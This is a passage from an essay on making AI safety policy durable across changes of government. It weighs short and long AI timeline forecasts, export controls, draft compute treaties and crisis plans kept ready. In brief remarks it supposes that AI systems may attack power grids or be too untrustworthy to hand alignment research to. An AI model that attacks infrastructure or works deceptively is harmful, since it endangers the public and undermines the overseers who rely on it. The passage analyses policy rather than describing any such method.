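Some safety work needs almost no help from government. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests supporting technologies that reduce the risks from AI, such as AI tools that speed up vaccine development in case somebody uses AI to engineer a disease. She thinks this would appeal to governments that care mainly about growth and innovation. Some companies also plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later systems safe.

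A hostile president could cut research grants, or put pressure on a company as the Defense Department did with Anthropic in 2026. But no president can undo an existing vaccine or a published method. A company that stops the work for four years loses time and perhaps staff, though its earlier results remain. The company does have to stay willing to spend money on safety, and competition probably threatens that more than elections do.

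Such measures may not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect AI systems to be able to attack power grids and other infrastructure before anyone has finished protecting them. They also think that early AI systems doing research may be too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to be given the problem. Strategies that hardly depend on governments are the least vulnerable to elections, but only governments can make every company follow them.

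### Fast and slow forecasts

Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

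Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 percent.

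If they are right, people who already hold power or will soon take their seats will make the most important decisions. Trump is due to stay in office until January 2029, more than a year after the forecast date. Safety advocates would need measures that work within months, such as export controls, an agreement among the companies or an understanding between Trump and Xi. A treaty or a new licensing agency would probably come too late. So would the deal in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which the same group published in July. *AI 2040* assumes that without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. On the group's November forecast, AI could replace human researchers about two years before the deal begins.

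Party turnover would still matter after that, because later governments would have to maintain whatever the present one started. If a pause began in mid-2027, a new president would take office about 18 months later. By then companies might have built, and set aside, models far more dangerous than today's, so letting the pause lapse could do more harm than it would now.

Durability matters most under slower forecasts. If the same technology arrived in 2035, a policy adopted in 2027 would have to survive handovers in 2029 and 2033 before it was most needed. If two extra years of negotiation won over enough of the other party to cut its chance of repealing the policy once in power from 50 to 10 percent, the policy's chance of surviving two elections would rise from about 50 to 89 percent. The extra negotiation would be well worth the time if the danger came in 2035, but useless if it came in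 2027.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The methods behind the November update gave dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. A government that cannot tell which forecast is right has good reason to start with measures that help whichever is right. Better security for models and research on verification can begin at once, and their results can last without a future president's agreement.

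### Plans kept ready

When governments are not interested in AI safety, advocates can prepare for a time when they are. Whittlestone recommends writing blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today but that one might want after an alarming accident or a startling new capability. She also recommends making the case for safety and finding policies that serve other goals too, such as preparing for cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues likewise offer their draft as something leaders could use quickly if they became alarmed.

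A government's interest in AI safety can return without a change of party. At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." By September 2026, under the same administration, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

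A plan written in advance easily survives a change of government, since it needs no votes and a hostile president has nothing to repeal. The White House pandemic playbook outlasted the office that wrote it. But a plan reduces no risk until somebody uses it, and the event that makes a government want it may be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. After Covid, the parties could not agree on what had gone wrong, and after Mythos, Trump's order covered only hacking. A plan is more likely to be useful if people in both parties already know it, and if it has separate parts that a government could adopt after different kinds of accident.

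Some preparation takes years, so it has to start before a crisis. Scher and colleagues would begin now by locating AI chips, developing tamper-resistant controls for them, practising verification with satellite images, and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. A government that had done this could put an agreement into force much sooner than one that had only the text.

Somebody also has to keep revising the draft treaties, including in years when no government is asking for them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium two years before the Berkeley one, drawing on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. AI has changed a great deal since then, and the compute limits in the Berkeley draft will go out of date as well.
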